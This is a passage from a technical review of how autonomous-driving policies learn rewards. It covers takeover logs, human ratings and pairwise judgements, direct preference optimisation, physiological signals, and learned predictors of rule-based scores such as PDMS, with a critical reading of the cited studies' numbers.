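The comparison with a random start is more informative because the rest of the training was the same. When Zhou and colleagues started practice at the moment of takeover, the policy hardly improved because it was too late to respond well. Starting as early as possible was not best either. The policy trained with DRARL still got stuck in 18% of the crossing cases, so it was more cautious than necessary.

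The evidence that DRARL can recognise needless takeovers is weaker. Zhou and colleagues took 2,400 frames of normal driving, treated each as a casual takeover, and found no reason in 92.5% of them. The share rose to 99.7% when they considered only road users within 20 metres. But a method that never found a reason would score 100%, and none of these frames came from a real takeover. The definition also excludes cases where the policy mishandles an ordinary situation. If a car misses its turn while everyone around it behaves normally, DRARL would probably discard the takeover.

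### Takeovers by a simulated expert

Public datasets of real takeovers are scarce, so some researchers generate them in simulation. In *TakeAD*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) let a policy drive in the CARLA simulator while a rule-based planner runs alongside it. The planner reads the true positions of all road users from the simulator. It takes over for two seconds if it detects a collision risk or if its steering command differs from the policy's by more than a fixed amount.

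TakeAD first trains the policy to imitate the planner's corrections, mixed with the policy's original training data. The policy then learns from preference pairs, in which the planner's action is preferred and the policy's own most probable action is rejected. Because this second stage changes the policy directly, without a separate reward model, Yang and colleagues class TakeAD as a preference method rather than as reinforcement learning.

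Liu and colleagues tested the policy on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. The policy completed 25.4% of routes on time and without a violation before the extra training, 29.8% after imitation alone, 33.2% after preference training alone and 34.9% after both. Repeating the cycle with newly collected takeovers raised the share to 40.8% after four rounds, and then progress stopped. The planner itself completed 83.5% by the same measure. Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap partly to the policy's cameras and network, which detect traffic lights but not their colour.

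TakeVLA adds supervision for the moments before a takeover. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds it from a vision-language-action model, which produces a short description of what the car should do and then a path. The model learns to imitate the simulated expert for the 2.5 seconds after a takeover. There is no expert action for the one second before the takeover, so the training data contain only a sentence suited to the coming problem, such as an instruction to stop at once to avoid a collision. The model has already learned to match its driving to its sentences, so an earlier warning should lead to earlier braking.

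The model then practises by reinforcement learning in reconstructions of the takeover scenes, with other road users replaying their recorded motion. For each scene it generates eight outputs, simulates two seconds of driving for each, and becomes more likely to produce those with above-average returns. At every simulated step the reward is

r = −(distance in metres from the expert's path) − 30 if the car overlaps another vehicle

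The reward therefore penalises a step in collision as much as a step 30 metres from the expert. The first term makes the correction part of the reward, and the 30 is another hand-picked number.

In TakeVLA's first round of training, takeover data and reworded descriptions raised the average time to collision from 7.23 to 7.53 seconds. Adding supervision for the one second before the takeover raised it to 7.99 seconds, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 8.16. Without the collision term in the reward, it fell to 7.54 seconds, and without the distance term, to 7.88. The two later steps changed the share of successful routes much less, from 68.0% to 68.4% and then 68.8%, so most of their benefit was a larger safety margin. After three rounds, TakeVLA completed 73.7% of routes, up from 64.8% before any takeover training.

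The policy drove best when takeovers supplied 20% of the samples in the imitation stage and worst when they supplied all of them. Takeovers cover only the situations that the policy found hard, and it can lose its ordinary driving skills if it trains on nothing else.

A simulated expert has perfect information and always uses the same rule to decide when to take over. TakeAD and TakeVLA are therefore good tests of what a model can learn from clean takeover data, but weak evidence about what it can learn from human drivers' logs.

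### Moving human corrections earlier

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses logs of human takeovers from production vehicles that drove under supervision in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. For every takeover, the car saved the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after, including sensor data and its own plans. After filtering, 11,162 segments remained, or about 186 hours.

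The driving model produces 32 planned trajectories of six seconds each, ten times a second, and follows the one it rates highest. For each recorded moment, Ren and colleagues assemble 134 candidates from three sources:

- the 32 plans, together with three copies of each that they stretch or shrink at random, typically by up to about 30% along and across the road
- the path that the car actually took, first under software control and then under human control
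- five copies of that path in which the human correction begins 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds earlier.

To shift a correction, they take the recorded positions from a later point in the log and move them to the car's current position. In the cyclist example, the 2.5-second shift makes the car brake half a second after the swerve. The car would stop 25 metres before the place where the human did, because the shifted path copies the human's braking at 5 m/s². A driver who had reacted that early could have stopped in the original place by braking at only 1.4 m/s². The candidates include such a gentle stop only if one of the model's own plans, or an altered copy of one, resembles it.

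Shifting fails when the car's motion has changed too much. One second before the takeover, the car is still doing 10 m/s, but a path shifted by 2.5 seconds would start from the log at 1.5 seconds after the takeover, when the car had slowed to 2.5 m/s. Ren and colleagues reject a shifted path if its starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 m/s, or its heading by more than 30 degrees, and use a randomly altered copy of the recorded path instead. Some of the shifted paths they keep still leave the road, because the correction suited a different stretch of it.

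A network then learns to score the candidates in each scene, which makes it a reward model. Part of its training is expert matching, where the target is the candidate closest to the recorded path rather than the recorded path itself, as in DriveIRL. The loss is the −log P of maximum-entropy IRL, with the scores in place of rewards.

The other part uses the takeover as a negative label. If a takeover happens within the next six seconds, training lowers the score of the recorded path s_rec relative to the alternatives:

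loss = log(1 + exp(s_rec − s_alt))

Here s_alt is the logarithm of the average exponentiated score of the other candidates. When s_alt is 0, the loss is 1.31 if the recorded path scores 1 and 0.13 if it scores −2. Ren and colleagues call this feedback unpaired because no particular alternative is labeled as better. Nobody drove the alternatives, so their outcomes are unknown. In the same six seconds, expert matching has a tenth of its usual weight.

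The finished scorer helps correct the training data. In the six seconds before a takeover, the highest-scoring candidate replaces the recorded path as the training target if it scores more than 0.1 points higher. Otherwise, the recorded path remains the target. The driving model then learns to imitate these targets, and the car doesn't need the scorer on the road.

### One takeover, second by second

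The table applies DRARL, TakeVLA and the method of Ren and colleagues to the takeover for the cyclist at time 0, assuming that a person and a simulated expert would take over at the same moment.

| Time (s) | Event | DRARL | TakeVLA | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 to −6 | Car and cyclist go straight | Finds nothing unusual | Doesn't use it | Imitate the recorded path |
| −6 to −3 | Car and cyclist go straight | Finds nothing unusual | Doesn't use it | Negative label; replace the path if a candidate scores clearly higher |
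| −3 to −1 | Cyclist swings out, car keeps its speed | The reason begins | Doesn't use it | As above |
| −1 to 0 | Car still keeps its speed | The reason continues | Learn to describe the need to brake | As above |
| 0 to 2 | Driver brakes to a stop | The reason has ended | Imitate the braking | Imitate the braking |

TakeAD would use only the last row, where it would also mark the braking as preferable to the policy's own action.

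The second row shows how crude the negative label is. Five seconds before the takeover, the cyclist was still riding straight and the car was driving properly. Ren and colleagues still label that moment as negative, because the path over the next six seconds includes the late braking. This can be useful, since the target then covers the period in which the car should have slowed down. But the labels would be the same if the driver had taken over only to stop at a bakery. Because the method doesn't identify needless takeovers, it relies on the scorer to rate the car's original behaviour so highly that either no candidate replaces it or the replacement is a similar plan.

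The margin of 0.1 is a weak safeguard, because under the scorer's formula a candidate that scores 0.1 higher than the recorded path is only about 11% more probable. Even so, the method replaced just 34% of the paths in the six-second window.

### How well the corrected data worked

Ren and colleagues tested the retrained driving model in closed loop on takeover scenes held out of training. They rebuilt the scenes with Gaussian splatting, which turns recordings into a 3D model that a simulator can use to render new camera views. A run succeeded if it passed automated checks for valid output and for collisions with road users, obstacles and kerbs. All methods in the table started from the same deployed model. The numbers of runs are calculated from the published rates.

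| Training after deployment | Successful runs out of 587 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 416 | 70.87% |
| Imitate paths adjusted by an optimiser with fixed costs | 422 | 71.89% |
| Imitate the best of the model's own 32 plans, as judged by a scorer | 431 | 73.42% |
| Imitate candidates chosen by fixed rules | 441 | 75.13% |
| Imitate the recorded paths directly | 442 | 75.30% |
| Optimise the planner through the scorer | 454 | 77.34% |
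| Full method | 479 | 81.60% |

Direct imitation helped mostly in unprotected left turns, where it raised the success rate from 43% to 64%, while the full method reached 72%. When another vehicle cut in, direct imitation did slightly worse than no training (85% against 87%), and the full method succeeded in 93% of runs. This fits the idea that imitating late corrections leads to late reactions, although the difference between direct imitation and no training is only five runs.

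The comparison with fixed rules is one of the few direct tests of a learned reward against a hand-written one on the same training data. The learned scorer led by 38 runs. It also chose paths closer to human driving on a separate set of expert recordings without takeovers. Its average error over six seconds was 1.56 metres, compared with 3.76 metres for the rules. This measure favours the learned scorer, which was trained to match human paths.

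Optimising the planner through the scorer to raise its plans' scores produced 25 fewer successes than training it to imitate the scorer's choices from a fixed list. Ren and colleagues suspect that the planner drifted towards paths unlike those the scorer had trained on, where its scores are less reliable. The scores, like DriveIRL's, also lack a common scale across scenes, so they can't be added up over a drive to give a return.

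Ren and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time. Hardware faults invalidated different runs each time, so the result for the full method varies slightly between comparisons.

| Change | Success rate | Full method on the same scenes |
|---|---|---|
| No altered copies of the model's plans | 73.23% | 81.48% |
| Five altered copies of each plan instead of three | 78.62% | 81.48% |
| Corrections shifted by 0.5 seconds only | 75.25% | 81.48% |
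| Corrections shifted by up to 1.5 seconds | 75.93% | 81.48% |
| Expert matching without negative labels | 77.16% | 81.39% |
| Preference pairs instead of negative labels | 76.31% | 81.39% |
| Replace the path whenever any candidate scores higher | 79.36% | 81.39% |

Shifting human corrections was not enough without a good supply of other candidates. Ren and colleagues modelled their preference pairs on TakeAD's, treating the recorded correction as the better choice. These pairs gave worse results than using no takeover labels, probably because human corrections are often late, whereas TakeAD's simulated expert reacts as soon as its trigger fires.

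Adding the 1- and 1.5-second shifts gained less than one point, but adding the 2- and 2.5-second shifts gained more than five. Drivers' delays may really be that long. Results may also vary by a few points between training runs, in which case the smaller differences in both tables mean little. Such variation is a less likely explanation for the 63-run improvement over the deployed model.

The simulated traffic repeats its recorded movements, so a car that brakes earlier than it did in the recording can be hit from behind. None of the listed checks covers comfort, progress or the route, although navigation was the most common reason for takeovers in the raw logs. A more hesitant car could therefore have passed more scenes without being better to ride in. Ren and colleagues report no road test, so it is unknown whether the retrained model would need fewer takeovers.

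## Collecting human ratings and bodily responses

A takeover shows that a driver rejected the car's plan, but not how bad the plan was or what would have been acceptable instead. Engineers can also draw several candidate trajectories on the same recording and ask raters to score each one or choose the better of two. For the cyclist who swings out, a rater could compare braking early, braking late and steering around, although the car in the log did only one of these.

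### Turning a choice into a reward

A choice between two paths gives only their order. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, links that order to rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

This is the maximum-entropy formula with two candidates. Suppose a reward model assigns a reward of 2.0 to early braking and 1.2 to late braking. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts a rater will prefer early braking with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 69%. If the rater prefers early braking, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37, and training pushes the two rewards further apart. If the rater prefers late braking, the loss is −log 0.31 = 1.17, and training pushes the rewards towards each other more than twice as hard as it pushes them apart in the first case.

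A single judgment from one rater can't show whether the probability of preferring one option in a pair is 69% or 95%. The model estimates the size of the difference by pooling many similar pairs, so careless raters make all differences look smaller. Comparisons within scenes also don't determine the relative scale of rewards between scenes, as was the case in DriveIRL's training.

Scores give more information per scene than comparisons do. Ratings of 10, 8 and 5 for three paths rank all three pairs and also show how much better one path is than another. But one rater's 8 may be another's 6, whereas comparisons don't depend on how people use the scale.

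### Waymo's Rater Feedback Score

The Waymo end-to-end dataset uses scores from trained raters. Xu and colleagues asked them to watch each 20-second recording and pick the moment when the car had to make an important decision. A motion-prediction model proposed up to 64 paths for the next five seconds. Software grouped these by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and usually kept fewer than 12. The raters then chose three, including at least one appropriate path and two that showed different and possibly worse behaviour.

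Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. If the car reacts late and then brakes more than necessary, the path scores 10 − 2 − 1 = 7. Raters can deduct more when several faults coincide. While judging, they also see how the other road users actually moved, which has the same drawback as log replay.

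In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) objected that the scores were expensive to collect and hard to interpret, because no public rubric explained the difference between a 7 and an 8. The deductions that Xu and colleagues published the same month partly address this objection, but an 8 can still mean either one safety fault or two minor ones. Taken literally, the rules would give an 8 to a path whose only fault is a collision, though raters presumably found other faults in such cases.

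The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) uses these ratings to grade a new plan by its distance from the three rated paths. For each rated path, the score is

s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

where s is the rating. To find d, the software divides the plan's forward error and its sideways error by their tolerances and takes the larger result. If the car starts at 11 m/s or faster, the tolerances are 4 metres forward and 1 metre sideways after three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after five. At low speeds they shrink to half. The software takes the best score among the three paths at each of the two times, averages the two results, and raises any average below 4 to 4.

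Suppose a fast-moving car's plan is closest to a path rated 10, and the other two paths are far away. After three seconds the plan is 6 metres short, so d = 1.5 and the score is 10 × 0.1^0.5 = 3.2. After five seconds it is 7 metres short, which is within the tolerance, so the score is 10. The plan's RFS is the average of the two scores, 6.6.

The minimum score of 4 discards some of the raters' judgments. A plan that exactly follows a path rated 2 gets a 4, and so does an excellent plan that resembles none of the three rated paths. A policy trained on this score can't learn that the first plan is worse. RFS also checks positions at only two moments, so a jerky plan and a smooth one can score the same.

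Waymo has published the ratings for all 479 validation segments but not for the 1,505 test segments. Xu and colleagues don't report how many raters took part, how often they agreed or what a label cost. Their evidence that the score works is indirect. They made three successive changes to a driving model that should help in rare situations, such as adding camera views, and its RFS rose each time, from 7.14 to 7.39 in total. They did not ask raters to judge the model's own plans.

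RFS measures something different from distance to the human path. Xu and colleagues found only a mild correlation between the two across 19 submissions to Waymo's public leaderboard. They also credit Poutine's score of 7.99 to the use of RFS as its training reward. AutoVLA, trained on displacement error, scored 7.56, but the two models also had different training data, so the reward may explain only part of the difference. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists two other methods among the leading scores on the hidden test, at 7.84 and 7.86. The gaps between these leaders are much smaller than the one point a rater deducts for unnecessary braking.

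### DriveCritic's pairwise judgements

Song and colleagues used comparisons and chose scenes where they expected rule-based scoring to fail. The rule-based score was EPDMS, an extended version of NAVSIM's PDMS that also covers lane keeping, traffic lights and driving direction. A car gets a zero for lane keeping if it stays more than half a metre from the lane centre for over two seconds, even if it moved over to pass a stopped vehicle.

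Each of the 5,730 pairs consists of the human's path and one from a fixed library. In 3,289 pairs, one path keeps to its lane and the other makes clearly more progress. In the other 2,441, the paths differ only in progress and the human's is slower, so the rater has to decide whether the human was sensibly cautious or needlessly slow.

The paper's main author alone labelled all 1,166 test pairs and discarded those that were too ambiguous. He preferred the human path in 608 of 663 lane-keeping pairs (92%) and in 304 of 503 progress pairs (60%). For the training pairs, Song and colleagues assumed that the human path was better in every lane-keeping pair and had GPT-5, OpenAI's vision-language model, label the rest. GPT-5's labels matched the author's on 82% of the progress pairs in the test set.

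The evaluator is a smaller vision-language model that receives camera images, a map showing the two paths, the car's speed and acceleration, and the rule-based scores for lane keeping and progress. It first learned to imitate GPT-5's written reasoning on 1,100 pairs. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for choosing the labelled path.

In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) retested DriveCritic on 862 of the same pairs, after removing those they considered ambiguous, and compared it with their own evaluator. In the second row of the table, the value for all pairs is calculated from the author's labels. The value for the 862 pairs is Sun and colleagues' result for displacement error, which always selects the human path because that path's error is zero.

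| Method | Agreement on all 1,166 pairs | Agreement on 862 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4% | 56.5% |
| Always choose the human path | 78.2% | 70.5% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| DriveJudge | Not tested | 82.8% |

Song and colleagues selected pairs on which EPDMS tends to fail, so the 41.4% is not a fair estimate of how often it is wrong in general. DriveCritic's 76.0% is also less impressive given that an evaluator that only recognised the human's path and chose it would have scored 78.2%. DriveIRL's tests showed that a network can learn to recognise the human's path, and DriveCritic's training labels favoured that path in every lane-keeping pair.

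On the 862 pairs, DriveCritic beats that shortcut by about six points. However, the 304 pairs that Sun and colleagues removed may be exactly the progress pairs in which the author preferred the slower human path. Both the number removed and the new share of preferred human paths are consistent with this. If so, the faster path is the right answer in every remaining progress pair, and the retest can't show whether an evaluator recognises sensible caution.

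Song and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure agreement between raters, which makes 76% hard to judge. If two raters agree on 80% of pairs, and they depart from the majority view independently and equally often, a perfect model of majority opinion would agree with either rater on only about 89% of pairs. The evaluator's own consistency is easier to measure. It made the same choice in 82% of pairs when Song and colleagues swapped the order of the two paths.

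### Asking whether driving was reasonable

For DriveJudge, Sun and colleagues asked annotators a simpler yes-or-no question, whether the driving in a clip was reasonable under the circumstances. The annotators judged 10,732 segments of human driving that had scored badly under the rules. Sun and colleagues cut these into 33,577 two-second windows, of which 15% showed unreasonable driving.

DriveJudge keeps the rules and uses a vision-language model to determine which ones apply. Its score is Σ g w s / Σ g w, where s is a path's score under a rule, w is the rule's fixed weight, and g is close to 0 if the model classifies the rule as irrelevant in that scene. When a car crosses into the opposite lane to get around roadworks, the model can drop lane keeping and still count collisions. To train the model, Sun and colleagues assumed that a rule didn't apply to a clip if annotators approved of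 the clip despite its low score under that rule.

On 1,083 test windows, DriveJudge scored a randomly chosen reasonable window above a randomly chosen unreasonable one 79% of the time, compared with 58% for EPDMS and 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that context helps when rules and people disagree. Sun and colleagues have not yet used DriveJudge as a reward for training a policy.

### Direct preference optimisation

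Engineers can use comparisons to fit a reward model and then train a policy with it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from language-model training, skips the separate reward model. Suppose a policy π should earn high rewards without moving far from a reference policy π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The best policy then gives each path a probability proportional to π_ref(τ) exp(R(τ)/β), which means that

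R(τ) = β log[π(τ) / π_ref(τ)] + constant

The constant is the same for every path in a scene, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. For a preferred path w and a rejected path l, the loss becomes

−log σ(β log[π(w) / π_ref(w)] − β log[π(l) / π_ref(l)])

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Suppose the reference policy gives each path a probability of 10%, and β is 0.1. The loss starts at 0.69. If training moves the probabilities to 20% and 5%, the difference inside σ is 0.1 × log 4 = 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. To imply the 0.8 difference in reward from the braking example, the policy would have to make the preferred path about 3,000 times as probable as the rejected one. A small β therefore allows very large changes to the policy.

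DPO is simpler than training a reward model first, but it gives engineers no separate reward function to inspect or reuse. It also depends heavily on the pairs they supply. TakeAD built its pairs from takeovers, while *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a logged human path and PDMS, without any raters.

The aim was to reject paths that look human but are unsafe. Suppose a human brakes in an emergency and stops 2 metres behind a lorry. A path that ends 3 metres further on hits the lorry, while one that ends 3 metres earlier is safe. Imitation penalises both equally because they are equally far from the human's path.

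DriveDPO's policy assigns probabilities to 8,192 standard paths, which Shang and colleagues obtained by clustering human driving. The policy first learns to favour paths with a high combined score for similarity to the human path and PDMS. The DPO stage then samples 1,024 paths from the policy and pairs the one with the best combined score, as the preferred path, with a rejected path, which is the closest to the human path among those with a PDMS below 30 out of 100.

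| Rejected path | PDMS after training |
|---|---|
| No DPO stage | 88.8 |
| Lowest combined score | 89.3 |
| Unsafe path closest to the preferred one | 89.7 |
| Unsafe path closest to the human's | 90.0 |

More than half of the 1.2-point gain came from choosing harder pairs. But Shang and colleagues used PDMS both to build the pairs and to measure the result, so the gain doesn't show that people would prefer the new driving. In closed loop on Bench2Drive, DriveDPO completed 30.6% of routes successfully, about the same as the earlier planner TCP (30.0%). Its comfort score there was 27, compared with 44 and 46 for two other planners. The paper reports no closed-loop result without the DPO stage, so it is unclear whether that stage helped there.

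### Heart rate, skin response and brain activity

Raters at a screen can't report what a ride feels like, and passengers can't give a score every second, so some researchers record bodily responses. In *Visceral Machines* (2018), licensed drivers with at least seven years' experience drove in a simulator while a sensor measured the pulse of blood through their skin, which changes under stress. A neural network learned to predict this response. The reward for a simulated car in a maze was a weighted average of a task reward, such as speed, and a reward for actions predicted to reduce stress.

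Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, used electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) to record the brain activity of twenty people during simulated driving in two scenarios. Motion sickness limited the number of participants. A network learned to predict from images of the scene when a characteristic brain response would occur, so the trained system needs no electrodes. Zhuang and colleagues report that policies rewarded with this prediction drove more safely in the CARLA simulator. The prediction network works only for the scenario it was trained on, so the result is weak evidence about driving in general.

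Yang and colleagues also cite *Optimizing Autonomous Driving for Safety* (2024), by Sun, Salami Pargoo and colleagues, which uses physical and physiological feedback in reinforcement learning. Skin response may be more practical to measure than EEG in an ordinary car. *Towards personalized human AI interaction* (2017), which combined EEG with pupil size and eye position, suggests measuring skin conductance, heart-rate variability and facial expressions where scalp electrodes are impractical.

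These signals carry some information about driving. The review *Motion Comfort Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers could detect abnormal braking from drivers' physiological signals before and after the braking. But the same review describes a test with ten volunteers in which manual driving caused the most stress. Steering takes effort, so the stress doesn't mean that the volunteers drove badly or disliked their own driving.

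A passenger's pulse may rise because of a cyclist, a phone call, the heat or motion sickness. The passenger may be startled even if the car brakes perfectly for the cyclist. A reward that penalises the response would then penalise meeting cyclists as well as driving badly near them. Predicting the response from images of the scene makes it more likely that the reward will confuse the two, because the images may show the cyclist more clearly than what the car did wrong. Heart rate also takes seconds to change, so it is hard to match a response to one action.

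A fairer experiment would take each person through the same simulated scene driven in two ways, in random order, and compare that person's responses to the two drives. The cyclist would then be the same in both drives, as it is when two candidate trajectories are compared for one scene.

### Whom to ask, and what to show them

Waymo used trained raters, and DriveCritic used a researcher with over five years' experience in the field. Experts may notice a legal fault that a passenger would miss, but they aren't the ones who will ride in the car. Whose preferences should count is a separate dispute. Having several people label the same few hundred pairs would at least show how much they disagree.

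Which pairs of paths people compare matters as much as which people compare them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information a comparison gives about the difference in reward is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the predicted probability that a rater prefers one path to the other. A pair with P = 69% is therefore about 20 times as informative as one with P = 99%. Close pairs alone are not enough, however, because the reward model also needs some clearly bad paths to learn how bad they are.

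Raters can judge from video whether a car reacted late or left too small a gap, but they can't judge comfort well that way. Song and colleagues left one of EPDMS's comfort scores out of their analysis because comfort is subjective and hard to assess by eye. A passenger in a real car can feel the braking but experiences only one path, and can't try the alternative in the same traffic. A motion simulator can repeat the scene, but it may make people sick.

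Suppose raters earn $30 an hour and need two minutes per pair. Each label then costs $1, so labelling all of DriveCritic's pairs would cost about $5,700, or $17,000 with three raters per pair. Waymo's procedure might take 15 minutes per scene, which would cost $7.50 for three scores. Rating a six-minute ride once costs $6 for the passenger's and the safety driver's time, excluding the car. At these prices, a project could afford several opinions on a few thousand well-chosen pairs, but not individual ratings for every scene in a fleet's logs.

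## Predicting rule-based scores from camera images

Scoring paths with rules is far cheaper than having people rate them. A program can check thousands of paths for collisions if it has the positions of the road's edges and of every road user over the next few seconds. Benchmarks such as NAVSIM include these labels, but most fleet logs lack them because labelling is expensive, so the rules can't be used to score paths in those logs.

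Several groups have trained reward models to predict a rule-based score from camera images. They compute the score on labelled data and train a network to reproduce it, so that engineers can later score unlabelled logs. The network reproduces any flaws in the rules and adds its own prediction errors.

### The PDMS formula

The usual target is the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS). *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper behind the benchmark, tests each planned path in four seconds of log replay. A program then calculates five subscores between 0 and 1 and combines them:

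PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

- NC, for no at-fault collision, is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- DAC, for drivable-area compliance, is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise.
- EP, for ego progress, is the car's progress along the route divided by the progress that a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed could safely make, up to a maximum of 1.
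- TTC, for time to collision, is 0 if the car ever comes too close to a collision, assuming it keeps its speed and heading, and 1 otherwise.
- C, for comfort, is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within fixed limits.

Suppose PDM-Closed could cover 40 metres in a scene, and a cautious path covers 24 metres without any fault. EP is 24/40 = 0.6, so the PDMS is 1 × 1 × (3 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.83. If the same path is shifted sideways until one wheel is off the road, DAC becomes 0 because the check covers the car's whole outline (*MORE*, 2026). The PDMS is then 1 × 0 × 10/12 = 0, the same as for a path that hits a pedestrian.

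The multipliers prevent progress from making up for a crash, which a plain weighted sum would allow. The terms inside the brackets can still offset one another. A path that covers all 40 metres but brakes too hard scores (5 + 5 + 0) / 12 = 0.83, the same as the cautious one. A car that never moves usually scores 7/12 = 0.58, because it loses only its progress points. A path that is perfect except for an even chance of a collision averages 0.5, so a scorer whose predictions about the surroundings are very uncertain will rate standing still higher.

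The weights of 5, 5 and 2 come from PDM-Closed and a 2023 nuPlan competition. *NAVSIM* calls them reasonable and robust because the top three entries in its own competition kept their order under equal weights. But that test doesn't measure whether passengers would trade comfort for progress at this rate.

### What EPDMS changes

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) revised an extended version, EPDMS, which has two more multipliers, for driving in the wrong direction and for running a red light. In the weighted average, three terms with a weight of 2 each, lane keeping and two measures of smoothness, replace the single comfort term. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) explains that one of the smoothness measures compares successive plans, so a planner loses points if it keeps changing how hard it plans to brake. The weights add up to 16, and the cautious path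 scores (3 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 16 = 0.88 if it has no faults.

EPDMS also waives a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. If the cautious path puts one wheel off the road, it still scores 0, unless the human also left the drivable area, perhaps to get round an obstacle. In that case the path scores 0.88 again, provided it breaks no other rule. The waiver doesn't depend on how far the human strayed, so if the human clipped the verge, EPDMS also waives the road-edge penalty for a plan that crosses a field.

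The full test has a second stage, in which the planner starts from positions near the human's endpoint and receives images rendered from a 3D reconstruction of the scene. Cao and colleagues compared 83 planners and found that the two-stage score explained 80% of the variation in nuPlan's closed-loop score, against 70% for a single stage. They had to leave out traffic lights, lane keeping and the comparison of successive plans, which nuPlan doesn't support. PDMS is a reimplementation of nuPlan's rule-based score, so the agreement shows that a short test can stand in for a longer one under much the same rules. Published EPDMS figures are also not all comparable. *DriveFuture* (2026) separates results from before and after a correction to the human waiver, because the correction changed the measure.

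### How DriveReward labels its paths

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DriveReward*, trained a small vision-language model to score trajectories from a front camera image. They started with labelled NAVSIM scenes and gathered candidate trajectories from the human driver's recorded drive, a bank of stored motions, and existing planners. The stored motions suited the car's current state but not necessarily the scene, so they provided many of the failures that logs lack. The planners' trajectories made the data more like what a policy in training would generate.

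NAVSIM's program computed the five PDMS subscores for each path, and Chen and colleagues added two more scores. One, command following, is 1 if the path ends within a set sideways distance of the human's endpoint, and 0 otherwise. It penalises a car that continues safely straight ahead where its route turns off, an error PDMS can miss. About 30% of the paths failed it.

Chen and colleagues also added a legality score, which is 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 otherwise. They got the labels by giving the camera images to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a much larger vision-language model, rather than by writing a geometric rule. To help the model, they drew the path on the image and marked any points where the rules had detected a collision or a departure from the road. The model also wrote an explanation of the scores.

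Labelling with a model avoids the need for a map of signals and lane markings, but the labels are only as reliable as the model. Chen and colleagues do not report that people checked the legality labels. A light that is red in the image may also turn green before the car reaches it.

The student model, which learns from these labels, has 1 billion parameters. Its inputs are the unmarked image, the route command, the car's speed and acceleration, and the path as a list of coordinates. It writes an explanation and then the scores. When Chen and colleagues removed the explanations from training, accuracy on collisions fell from 80.6% to 71.3%, and the average error in progress rose from 0.23 to 0.42. Pre-training on 800,000 general questions about driving made almost no difference.

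### How accurate the copy is

Chen and colleagues tested the student on 5,000 samples from NAVSIM's test set. They left out the time-to-collision score, which they considered close enough to the collision score, and the comfort score, which was almost always 1. The middle column of the table shows results for a model of the same size, trained on the same dataset but without the driving questions or an added module for 3D geometry.

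| Score | DriveReward student | Simpler 1-billion model | Qwen3.5-4B without this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, accuracy | 80.6% | 72.2% | 59.9% |
| Drivable area, accuracy | 81.2% | 75.6% | 61.5% |
| Command following, accuracy | 99.9% | 95.5% | 80.1% |
| Legality, accuracy | 97.6% | 92.2% | 78.8% |
| Progress, average error | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.60 |

The two best results are the least informative. The 97.6% is how often the student agrees with the large model's labels on whether a path is legal, and since violations are rare in the data, a student that called every path legal would also score well. Command following must be easy to predict, because the student gets it right almost every time without seeing where the human went. Most of the paths that fail to follow the command probably fail in obvious ways, such as turning left on a command to go straight.

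Collisions and road edges matter most, because either can reduce the score to 0, and the student mispredicts each on nearly one path in five. If these errors are independent, it predicts both correctly on only about 65% of paths. An error of 0.23 in progress shifts PDMS by another 0.23 × 5/12, or about 10 points on the 100-point scale that papers use for results.

Some of this error is unavoidable because the rules use the recorded future, while the student gets only the current camera image. If a cyclist swings out two seconds after the image, the rules record a collision for a path that looked safe when the car chose it. A camera-based model can at best predict how often such a path leads to a collision in similar scenes. That may even be a better reward for training a policy, because it depends on what a driver could have foreseen rather than on luck.

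### What a policy gains from it

Chen and colleagues further trained three policies, already trained by imitation, using the student's predicted PDMS as the reward. They also trained some policies with the exact rule-based score, and some with that score plus the student's ratings for command following and legality.

| Policy and test | Before | Student's PDMS | Exact PDMS | Exact PDMS plus two ratings |
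|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B, NAVSIM PDMS | 80.8 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| InternVL3-8B, NAVSIM PDMS | 85.6 | 86.8 | 87.9 | 88.4 |
| DiffusionDriveV2, NAVSIM PDMS | 89.1 | 90.7 | Not reported | Not reported |
| InternVL3-8B, Bench2Drive driving score | 40.2 | 51.4 | 55.0 | 57.1 |

On NAVSIM, two policies have results for both rewards, and the student's reward improved them a little over half as much as the exact rules did. This is respectable for a model that sees one camera image, and it suggests that many of the student's errors average out over training.

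The Bench2Drive result is stronger evidence. Its closed-loop driving score combines route completion with penalties for infractions, so it differs from the quantity the student learned to predict. The student had also trained only on real images, whereas Bench2Drive uses computer graphics. The student's reward still produced about three quarters of the gain from the exact rules, and the share of successful routes rose from 14.5% to 20.8%. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the intended use on unlabelled logs.

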